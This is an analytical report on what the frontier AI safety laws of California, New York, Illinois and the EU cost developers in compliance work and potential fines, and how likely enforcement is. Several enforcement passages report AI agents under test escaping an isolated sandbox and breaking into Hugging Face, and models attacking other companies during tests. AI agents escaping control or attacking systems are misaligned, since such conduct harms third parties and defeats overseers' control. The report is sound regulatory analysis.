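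Whether a cost is material is a matter of judgment. One percent of OpenAI's 2025 research and development budget is $192 million, less than four days' spending. The company more than doubled that budget in a year, so a change of 1 percent would be hard to notice. Five percent is about $960 million, which might lead it to postpone a project. At the memo's original prices, compliance for six models a year costs about $9 million. The actual cost would have to be about 20 times that to reach 1 percent of OpenAI's budget and about 100 times that to reach 5 percent. For Anthropic the multiples are about 8 and 40, and they have certainly grown since, because its spending commitments now far exceed its 2025 budget.

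It is unlikely but possible that the cost estimate is too low by a factor of 20. A factor of 100 is less plausible, because it would mean nearly a thousand extra staff to comply with laws that mostly require documents.

The cost of compliance also barely depends on the size of the model. Under the memo's rule, internal evaluation rises by a third for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rule held past 10^26, internal evaluation would cost about €215,000 more for a 10^27 model than for a 10^26 one, while the computing bill would rise by at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

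### Are official estimates too low?

Governments tend to underestimate how long the paperwork they require takes, according to Will Rinehart (2025) in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. His main example is a California privacy rule that requires some businesses to carry out a risk assessment before they process sensitive personal data. The state's economists talked to people in the industry and estimated that compliance would take each business 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour.

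Rinehart then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the first-year hours. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580, three to five times the official figure, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. The gap was proportionally larger for later years. The state had estimated 18 to 36 hours annually, while Claude and Grok estimated 150 to 240 and ChatGPT 40 to 150.

The comparison is suggestive at best. A language model has no record of the hours compliance officers worked on a rule that was still new, so its answer is a plausible guess that depends on the prompt. Agreement between Claude and Grok is weak evidence because they were trained on much of the same text. Rinehart calls all the estimates heroic and offers the simulations as a gut check.

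He also points out that the state priced the work at in-house wages, although many businesses will hire consultants. At a market rate of $148 an hour for a cybersecurity consultant, the same 120 hours cost $17,760. He also cites a 2018 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that agencies often relied on the personal judgment of staff, with little checking afterwards. However, the review found errors in both directions, with one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

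His other example is closer to the frontier laws. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that companies with very large AI models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Claude's estimate was 1,140 hours, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association told the bureau that its figure was far too low. The chief executive of a crypto-payments company guessed that the rule might cost a business between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

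If the highest of these numbers is right, quarterly federal reporting, a heavier duty than the states' quarterly summaries, would cost a company less than a million dollars a year. Rinehart reaches totals in the billions because the privacy rule could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. The frontier laws apply their main duties to perhaps half a dozen companies, each with at least $500 million in revenue, so the same error per company produces a much smaller total and a much smaller share of each budget.

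His largest discrepancy can also test the $18 million estimate for evaluation and documentation. Claude and Grok's highest figure for later years, 240 hours, is about 13 times the lowest official one. If the $18 million were too low by the same factor, the true cost would be about $240 million, or 1.3 percent of OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending. That is noticeable in a budget, but still well below 5 percent.

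Almost no official estimates exist of what it costs to comply with the frontier laws themselves. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis estimates costs for the state's own departments but not for developers. In a letter reproduced in the analysis, the bill's sponsors called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", but they gave no figure either.

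### Industry's objections

Opponents of SB 53 included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The fullest argument in the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis comes from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. It called the burden impractical because developers would have to plan for every conceivable misuse, including speculative ones, which would take time away from real harms. It also warned that transparency reports would help competitors and attackers, and that even explaining a redaction could reveal sensitive information.

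Part of that letter concerns an earlier version of the bill. In it, the trade group objects to a threshold of $100 million in compute costs, which the enacted law doesn't contain, and worries about startups, which the law mostly exempts. Its complaint about having to plan for every misuse is also hard to reconcile with a law that lets each company choose its own thresholds and covers only catastrophic harm. Its concern about disclosure is stronger. If a report gives rivals useful hints about a model's weaknesses or a company's methods, the loss could exceed the cost of writing the report, and outsiders can't measure that loss. The trade group gave no dollar figure for any of these burdens.

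Objections to the RAISE Act have focused on the prospect of many different state laws. Bradford Newman, a partner at Eversheds Sutherland, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that large developers will have to follow the strictest rules everywhere or pull out of some jurisdictions, and that a country with 50 sets of highly technical rules cannot compete in AI. That would be a serious cost. So far, though, the states have copied each other, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a de facto national standard. The similarity of the first three laws doesn't guarantee that later ones will match.

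Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage assessed the staff needed to comply with the European code in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He judged that a big company already taking reasonable steps on major risks would need at most one additional program manager, lawyer and engineer. He allowed that it might be more, but "certainly not several dozen". At $1 million each, three people would cost $3 million a year, about a sixth of the $18 million above. His judgment concerns a draft and assumes a mature safety program, so it describes the leading laboratories better than a newcomer.

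He made one exception, for an expensive requirement in the draft. It set a target for the engineering hours a company spends drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities in evaluations that support the highest risk ratings. Those hours were to equal 75 percent of the hours spent on the company's largest project unrelated to safety, which might be training the next frontier model, with dozens or even hundreds of people. If that project had 200 engineers, the target would require 150 on these evaluations, at a cost of $150 million a year under the same assumption about pay. Brundage thought companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or cut back sharply on other work, and he recommended dropping the target. Unlike the cost of a duty to publish, the cost of meeting this target would rise with the effort a company puts into its next model, so it would directly affect decisions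 to scale.

### Scarce evaluators and lost time

The shortage of qualified evaluators may matter more than the money. Few people can competently judge the safety of a frontier model, and many of them work at the laboratories or already evaluate models for them. In 2023 the outside evaluators were academics and nonprofits, so The Future Society had to guess what a commercial evaluation would cost. Brundage saw no evaluator able to cover every kind of risk and doubted there ever would be one, because mastering them all would amount to starting a parallel company.

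The Illinois rule against financial ties between auditor and developer further reduces the number of eligible auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audits start in 2028, which gives auditors roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to build the necessary expertise. If several developers then compete for the same few firms, prices will rise. Even at $30,000 a day, the larger audit described above would cost $39 million, or 0.2 percent of OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending. A shortage of auditors would do more harm than higher prices if it drew capable people away from testing models to checking documents. Brundage had a similar worry about the code, and suggested that regulators accept existing system cards with short supplements so that safety staff would not have to rewrite them.

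Delay could cost far more than compliance. OpenAI earns about $10 billion a quarter, or $3.3 billion a month. If a new flagship model raised revenue by 5 percent, each month of delay would cost about $170 million in sales, five times the $34 million annual total for compliance. The 5 percent is a guess, and some of those sales would only arrive later, but even a 1 percent increase would put a month's delayed sales at about $33 million, roughly the cost of a year's compliance.

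Article 28b could have caused such delays because it required a developer to comply before putting a model on the market. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, The Future Society expected an average of 1.9 external evaluations of three months each. If they ran one after the other once the model was finished, they would take 5.7 months and, on the same assumption, cost OpenAI nearly $1 billion in sales. The memo counted the evaluators' fees and the staff time but not the cost of the delay.

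The laws that passed mostly avoid delaying releases. A developer can write its transparency report while it tests the model and publish it on release day. The Illinois audit covers a year of compliance and doesn't hold up any particular model. A release can still slip if a company's own framework commits it to tests that take longer than planned, but the company chose those tests and can publicly revise them. The start of a training run depends even less on compliance work, apart from the registration that New York and Illinois require.

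## How large are the maximum fines?

California, New York and Illinois cap the fine for each violation at between $1 million and $3 million, whatever the size of the company. The European Union caps it at 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Based on 2025 revenue, that cap ranges from $138 million for Anthropic to $12.1 billion for Alphabet. The state totals depend on how many violations a court counts, and none of the three states defines a violation. Courts and regulators can impose much less than these maximums.

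### The caps and the breaches that trigger them

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer owes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Attorney General has to sue to collect it.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one, again according to severity. The Illinois General Assembly chose the same amounts.

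| Law | Maximum fine | Breaches that can lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Missing or noncompliant document; false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's framework; unreported critical safety incident; failure to follow the company's own framework |
| New York: RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one | The same four |
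| Illinois: SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one | The same four, plus a missed annual audit |
| New York and Illinois: registration | $1,000 a day, plus an amount equal to any unpaid fees | No current disclosure statement; uncorrected false information in the statement; late payment of the state's fee |
| EU: AI Act, Article 101 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breach of the Act's rules for general-purpose models; failure to answer a request for information, or a misleading answer; failure to take a measure the European Commission requested; failure to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation |

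No state's list includes training or releasing a dangerous model. If a company accurately describes a serious risk, follows its own framework and releases the model anyway, it owes no fine under these sections. Illinois also left its whistleblower rules off its list, so a company that never sets up the required anonymous reporting channel breaks the law but doesn't risk this penalty.

The registration penalties are small. A company that operates in New York for a full year without a disclosure statement would owe $365,000 in daily fines. The charge for unpaid fees is less clear, because "an amount equal to the assessments owed" could mean the debt itself or a second payment of the same size. The daily fines are in addition to any other penalty in the law, so the Attorney General could perhaps treat the missing statement as a missing document and seek up to $1 million more.

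In the EU, the European Commission imposes the fine itself, without suing first. *Article 101* sets the maximum at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher amount for companies with a turnover above €500 million, including all five in the budget table.

Three of the four grounds for an EU fine concern cooperation with the Commission. A company could therefore meet every safety duty in the Act and still be fined the full 3 percent for withholding a document from investigators.

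### Intent and negligence

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", so a company that took reasonable care but still made a mistake should escape a fine. Article 101 doesn't define negligence, but a company with a large legal department would struggle to explain why it overlooked a duty written in the Act. The requirement probably protects companies most when the Act is vague about what a duty requires, such as how thorough a risk assessment must be.

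When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The article doesn't specify whether those commitments raise or lower the fine. A company that kept them would expect a lower fine, but one that signed the code and ignored it might be fined more than one that never signed.

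The state laws don't require intent or negligence for most breaches. Only the ban on false statements has a good-faith exception. If a clerk forgets to send California a quarterly summary, the company has violated SB 53, and the fact that the mistake was unintentional can only affect the size of the penalty.

SB 53 gives courts little guidance on that judgment. California's antitrust law has the same $1 million maximum per violation, but *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* lists what a court should consider, including the number of violations, how long the misconduct lasted and whether it was willful. SB 53 mentions only severity. A court would probably treat a deliberate omission as more severe than a careless one, but the penalty section doesn't require it to.

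### What counts as one violation

Suppose a large developer releases a model and publishes its transparency report 100 days late. California can collect at most $1 million if that is one violation, or $100 million if each day of delay is a separate violation.

The text of SB 53 favors the lower figure. The penalty applies to a developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", so the natural unit is the document. SB 53's penalty section also lacks the daily rule that the California Legislature included elsewhere in the same code. *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, part of the state's separate AI Transparency Act, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a discrete violation.

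The New York and Illinois laws each fine a company $1,000 for every day it has no disclosure statement, but their main penalty sections don't mention days. It would be odd for a legislature to spell out a daily fine of $1,000 for a missing disclosure statement, yet set a daily fine of up to $3 million for a missing transparency report without saying so.

Violations are harder to count for the other breaches. Each false statement seems to count separately, so a system card with three false claims could produce three violations, or four if the claims also make the document noncompliant. An unreported incident could count twice, once for failing to report the incident and once for failing to send a document.

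There is no obvious way to count violations of a framework. If a company trains a model for three months without the security upgrade its framework requires, a court could find one violation, because there is one framework. It could also count each broken commitment, each model or each of the roughly 91 days. In California, the maximum fine would be $1 million for a single violation and $91 million if the court counted each day.

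This is the breach that matters most for the decision to train a larger model. On the narrowest count, the maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.7 percent of the low training budget of $140 million and 0.03 percent of the high one of $3 billion. On the widest count, the maximum fine is 65 percent of the low budget and 3 percent of the high one.

Two law firm summaries, Morrison Foerster's and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), restate the caps without explaining how to count violations. A court will have to decide, unless a legislature amends its law or New York's regulator, which can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, defines a violation first.

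### A developer that fails on 13 documents

A large developer could fail, in one year, to produce 13 documents that the laws require: one framework, three transparency reports, four quarterly summaries and five incident reports. If each missing document is one violation, the maximum fine in California is $13 million, at $1 million per violation.

New York's maximum depends on what "subsequent" means. If it covers every violation after the first, the maximum for 13 violations is $1 million + 12 × $3 million, or $37 million. But higher penalties for repeat violations are often meant for companies that a court has already penalized. If New York's courts read the law that way, all 13 violations in a first lawsuit would count as first violations, and the maximum would be $13 million. The statute doesn't mention an earlier judgment, which favors the $37 million reading. The wording in Illinois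 leaves the same question open.

Courts might not count one violation per document. A judge might treat four missed quarterly summaries as a single continuing failure. Applied to each kind of duty, that reading would reduce the 13 documents to four violations. A state could instead argue for daily counting despite the wording. For that case, the table assumes that every document is 30 days late.

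| How a court counts | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| One violation for each kind of duty, four in all | $4 million | $10 million |
| One for each document; the $3 million cap applies only after an earlier penalty | $13 million | $13 million |
| One for each document; every violation after the first is subsequent | $13 million | $37 million |
| One for each document for each day it is late | $390 million | $1.17 billion |

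The daily reading is the least likely, for the reasons above. On the same facts, the other readings of New York's statute still give maximum fines that differ by a factor of almost four.

Five unreported incidents in a year is an extreme assumption, because the laws define critical safety incidents very narrowly. Without the incident reports, eight documents remain, and the maximum fines are $8 million in California and $22 million in New York, under the reading of New York's law that gave $37 million with the incident reports included.

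Failing to publish a transparency report can violate all three states' laws, and their penalty sections give no credit for a fine paid in another state. From 2028, when the framework and audit duties begin in Illinois, a developer with the same 13 failures and a missed audit could be fined $40 million there. Fines of $13 million in California and $37 million in New York would bring the total to $90 million. OpenAI spent that much on research and development every 41 hours in 2025.

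### The EU cap for each company

The table applies the 3 percent to each company's 2025 revenue from the budget table. The last two columns compare the result with the state maximums in the 13-document example.

| Company | Revenue, 2025 | EU maximum (3 percent) | Multiple of California's $13 million | Multiple of New York's $37 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | nearly $4.6 billion | about $138 million | 11 | 4 |
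| OpenAI | $13.07 billion | $392 million | 30 | 11 |
| SpaceX, parent of xAI | $18.67 billion | $560 million | 43 | 15 |
| Meta | about $201 billion | about $6.0 billion | 460 | 160 |
| Alphabet | about $403 billion | about $12.1 billion | 930 | 330 |

The EU maximum is roughly 10 to 1,000 times California's. It is closer to New York's, and for Anthropic it is only four times as large. A court would have to find 132 violations at New York's rates to match OpenAI's EU maximum, but, as estimated earlier, a large developer would publish or file only about 20 documents a year to comply with all three state laws.

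OpenAI's EU maximum equals about 2 percent of its 2025 research and development spending, or a little over a week of it. Alphabet's maximum is 88 times Anthropic's, mostly because Alphabet sells advertising and cloud services. The cap depends on the whole company's revenue, so two developers with equal revenue would have the same cap even if one trained a single enormous model and the other trained several small ones. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used in training.

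Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, but it is not entirely clear whether that means the whole corporate group. The law firm Freshfields reads it that way in *EU AI Act unpacked*. The difference could be large for xAI, because 3% of the AI unit's own 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion is $96 million, while 3% of revenue for the whole of SpaceX is $560 million. Freshfields' reading is the safer assumption, because a narrower one would let a group reduce its exposure by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

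Unlike the state caps, which don't change with revenue, this maximum also depends on which year's revenue counts. The cap uses the "preceding financial year", but the article doesn't specify what the year must precede. If it is the year before the Commission's decision, a fine in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue. Anthropic had revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth-quarter revenue only equals its third, the total for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion, 11 times the figure in the table.

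Article 101 also doesn't specify whether the 3 percent cap applies to a whole decision or to each infringement. It refers once to a "periodic penalty payment", which normally means a charge that accumulates until a company complies, but it sets no rate for one and doesn't expressly give the Commission power to impose one. The table assumes a single fine with a single cap.

Before it imposes a fine, the European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the company at least 21 days to reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk.

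### How the state caps fell

Amendments in the final weeks before SB 53 passed cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and listed 13 changes, including the lower penalty. Other changes removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

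The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which opposed the bill, still called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" in a joint letter reproduced in the Assembly's floor analysis. They argued that it would punish developers acting in good faith for technical mistakes without deterring real harm. They asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty, and for enforcement to focus on material failures.

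The bill made $1 million the maximum fine and tied the amount to severity, so a trivial mistake should cost much less than the $1 million the letter assumes. The letter's request for time to correct mistakes is more persuasive, because the penalty section has no grace period and doesn't limit penalties for missing documents to material failures, so a company has to rely on the Attorney General's restraint.

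Supporters mostly defended having a penalty at all. Anthropic's letter in the same analysis welcomed a law under which companies would be publicly accountable for their own commitments "or face monetary penalties". It warned that, without such a law, competition could give laboratories growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic didn't argue for a particular amount, but its argument works only if the penalty outweighs those incentives. It is doubtful that $1 million would do so for a company with billions in revenue.

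New York also cut its maximum fines tenfold. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. The version that Governor Hochul negotiated lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

The published explanation for New York's lower penalties is consistency with California. Morrison Foerster describes them as part of an amendment that brought the two laws closer together, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that negotiators replaced much of the bill's text with California's. Engadget notes that President Trump had signed an order the same month calling for "a minimally burdensome national standard", but doesn't claim that the order caused the cut. None of these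 accounts quotes Hochul or the bill's sponsors on why the penalties should be lower. The two laws' penalties still differ, since New York kept a higher cap for subsequent violations.

The negotiations cut the maximum fine by nine-tenths and also changed what developers could be fined for. The original bill barred them from deploying a frontier model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to BillTrack50. The final law has no such ban.

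At the original rates, the maximum fines for the 13 failures would have been $130 million in California and $370 million in New York ($10 million for the first failure and $30 million for each of the other 12). The New York figure would have been close to OpenAI's EU maximum of $392 million and well above Anthropic's $138 million. The comparison is approximate because the earlier bills required a somewhat different set of documents.

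## How likely is a fine, and how large would it be in practice?

No regulator appears to have fined an AI developer under any of these laws by the end of November 2026, partly because the laws are so new. Only California's and the EU's are in force, and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines in August. Any estimate has to rely on one prominent allegation, one round of European inquiries and the record of older laws.

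### The allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its February 5 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "High" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework, which SB 53 obliges it to follow, calls for extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the company also rated the model High in biology and released it with the safeguards for that category, so the dispute was only about cybersecurity.

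OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It conceded, however, that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already ranked first in the world on a benchmark of autonomous work, and argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

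The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public since. California's Code of Civil Procedure generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, and SB 53's penalty section sets no period of its own. If the general rule applies, a claim about the release will expire in February 2027, unless the two sides have agreed to extend the deadline.

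A framework dispute is unlikely to be much more favorable to an enforcer than this one. The commitment and the model's rating were both public, and OpenAI admitted that its text was unclear. OpenAI still had a plausible defense, because it had written the rule it was accused of breaking. A developer that expects such disputes has a reason to write its next framework more loosely.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over a cyberattack by its AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim for SB 53 penalties. However, the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

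### The Commission's first requests

The European Commission moved faster. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the office.

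The Commission did not initially name the recipients. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests.

Such requests often come before a formal investigation, but they aren't accusations. On October 11 the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had announced no finding of a breach, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have a transition period, which rules out some of the easier cases for now.

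A missing summary of training data is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, so the first EU fine may well be for that kind of missing paperwork. Such a fine would be weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a company that trained a larger model without adequate safeguards.

### What older European laws have cost companies

Three other EU laws cap fines at a percentage of worldwide turnover. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows fines of up to 4 percent for the most serious breaches. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, allows up to 6 percent, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest technology companies, allows up to 10 percent for a first infringement.

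The table covers the three largest GDPR fines up to 2025, the first DSA fine, the two DMA fines of 2025 and a more recent DMA fine on Google, which etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) puts at €890 million in total. Turnover is for the last full financial year before the decision, converted at that year's average exchange rate. The turnover figures for ByteDance and X are rough. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is private, so its row uses a press figure of $155 billion. The social network X published no accounts, so its row uses the $3.2 billion that SpaceX's AI unit, which includes X, earned in 2025.

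| Law and company | Turnover | Maximum fine | Fine imposed | Share of maximum | Share of turnover | Time from opening to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: Meta, May 2023 | €111 billion | €4.4 billion | €1.2 billion | 27% | 1.1% | 33 months |
| GDPR: Amazon, July 2021 | €338 billion | €13.5 billion | €746 million | 5.5% | 0.22% | 38 months, from the complaint |
| GDPR: TikTok, April 2025 | about €143 billion | about €5.7 billion | €530 million | about 9% | about 0.37% | 43 months |
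| DSA: X, December 2025 | about €2.8 billion | about €170 million | €120 million | about 70% | about 4.2% | 24 months |
| DMA: Apple, April 2025 | €361 billion | €36 billion | €500 million | 1.4% | 0.14% | 13 months |
| DMA: Meta, April 2025 | €152 billion | €15 billion | €200 million | 1.3% | 0.13% | 13 months |
| DMA: Google, July 2026 | €357 billion | €36 billion | €890 million | 2.5% | 0.25% | about 28 months |

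The Google time assumes that the fines ended the investigations that the Commission opened in March 2024.

The median fine was 5.5 percent of the maximum. For OpenAI, whose maximum under the AI Act is $392 million, that would be about $22 million. Fines as a share of turnover are probably a better guide, because the maximums differ so much between laws. The median share was 0.25 percent, which would be about $33 million on OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

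X is the outlier, but its ratio depends on whose revenue counts. If the maximum is based on all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, the fine would be about 12 percent of it instead of 70 percent. If X's own revenue is the right base, the Commission fined a fairly small company more than 4 percent of its turnover, which is above the AI Act's 3 percent cap. OpenAI and Anthropic had much less revenue in 2025 than Meta or Apple, so they could be fined close to the cap.

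The sample overrepresents large fines, because it includes the biggest penalties under the GDPR and leaves out every case that ended without a fine. In 2024, for example, TikTok withdrew a rewards program that the Commission was investigating under the DSA, made the withdrawal binding and was not fined. A developer could offer the AI Office a similar deal.

The median case took 28 months. If the Commission had opened a formal case when it sent its first requests, on that schedule it would impose a fine around the end of 2028. Leading developers release several models a year, so the company would probably have replaced the model in question long before then.

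These fines are a weaker guide to the American laws, where the caps are flat. California's privacy law is a closer comparison, because the same Attorney General's office enforces it. The office could enforce that law from July 2020, and its first public settlement came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million. In 2025 the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million. Under SB 53, payments of that size would amount to the full $1 million penalty for one or two violations.

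### Would anyone notice a breach?

A regulator can only fine a breach it knows about. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group wanted a stronger federal law, but its description fits what has happened since.

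In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Lawmakers had this kind of loss of control in mind, but SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the attack fell below the law's harm threshold because it injured nobody, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A state emergency official told lawmakers on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

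The public learned of the attack because the victim, Hugging Face, detected it. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. If a company trained a model without the security upgrade its framework required, no outsider would be likewise placed to notice, because the violation would stay inside the company.

Self-reporting may miss many incidents. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Few if any of the incidents would have been reportable under SB 53, so the gap doesn't prove a breach. It does suggest that subpoenas reveal far more than voluntary disclosure, but investigators usually issue them only after a scandal.

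Violations could become easier to detect. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. In September California adopted a framework for independent AI audits and a registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), which would make it easier to add an audit requirement for frontier developers. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). On November 18 the state published recommendations for further legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

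### Who decides whether to act

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53 penalties. The public cannot sue over a breach, although employees can sue over retaliation against whistleblowers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company therefore faces penalty suits from only one office, which has many other duties, whereas a law that lets private parties sue would expose it to every litigant with a grievance.

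California Attorney General Rob Bonta called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority" in September, according to Cheng (2026) in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reported that his office was already building an AI oversight program by February. But he can still choose a statute other than SB 53, and he appears to have built his largest AI case on the unfair competition law, which allows penalties of $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. He probably did so because he could pursue the Hugging Face attack without proving a breach of OpenAI's framework or a harm that meets SB 53's definitions.

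Staffing is more likely to be the constraint in Brussels. The Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 people in 2025, and they handled research funding and industrial policy as well as enforcement. Prović counted about 33 models above the EU threshold that summer. In May 2026 the office still depended on developers to volunteer access to their models, and four or five meetings with Anthropic had not secured access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand that access. It is also building its own test environments, according to etailment, but will need skilled people to run them.

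Signing the code of practice probably lowers the risk. The Commission promises signatories "increased trust", but under the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. In *The EU AI Act*, the law firm Slaughter and May doubts that companies can be very confident that signing will help them defend against a later case. It sees the highest risk for companies that haven't signed and lack a good argument that their own approach complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta would therefore be a more natural first target than its safety record alone would suggest.

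### The federal government's opposition

On December 11, 2025, before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It can't cancel a state law by itself, because only Congress or a court can.

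According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, company executives met Trump in Washington in late September to endorse an approach that favors self-regulation.

This affects enforcement even while the state laws remain in force. A company that California sued under SB 53 could argue that the statute is unconstitutional, possibly with the Justice Department on its side, and the state could lose the whole law over a $1 million penalty. Unfair competition and nuisance laws apply to every business, so they are harder to attack as AI regulation, which gives an attorney general a second reason to sue under them instead of SB 53. If Congress adopted a three-year freeze like the one in the June draft, state fines would fall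 to roughly zero for that period, though the federal law could include its own penalties.

Nothing in California's first year supports the counterargument that states will hurry to enforce their laws to show that they are useful.

### Estimates

The probabilities below estimate how likely a large developer is to pay a fine under each law if it commits one serious breach, such as ignoring its own framework or withholding several required documents. Each state estimate multiplies the chances that the breach comes to light, that the enforcer uses that particular law, that the case ends in a fine, and that the law is still in force by then. The EU estimates leave out the last factor because the AI Act faces no comparable threat. The EU fines are based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

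All the figures are judgments, and no data set supports them directly.

| Law and estimate | Comes to light | Enforcer uses this law | Ends in a fine | Law still in force | Probability of a fine | Size of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, low | 10% | 25% | 80% | 50% | 1% | $250,000 |
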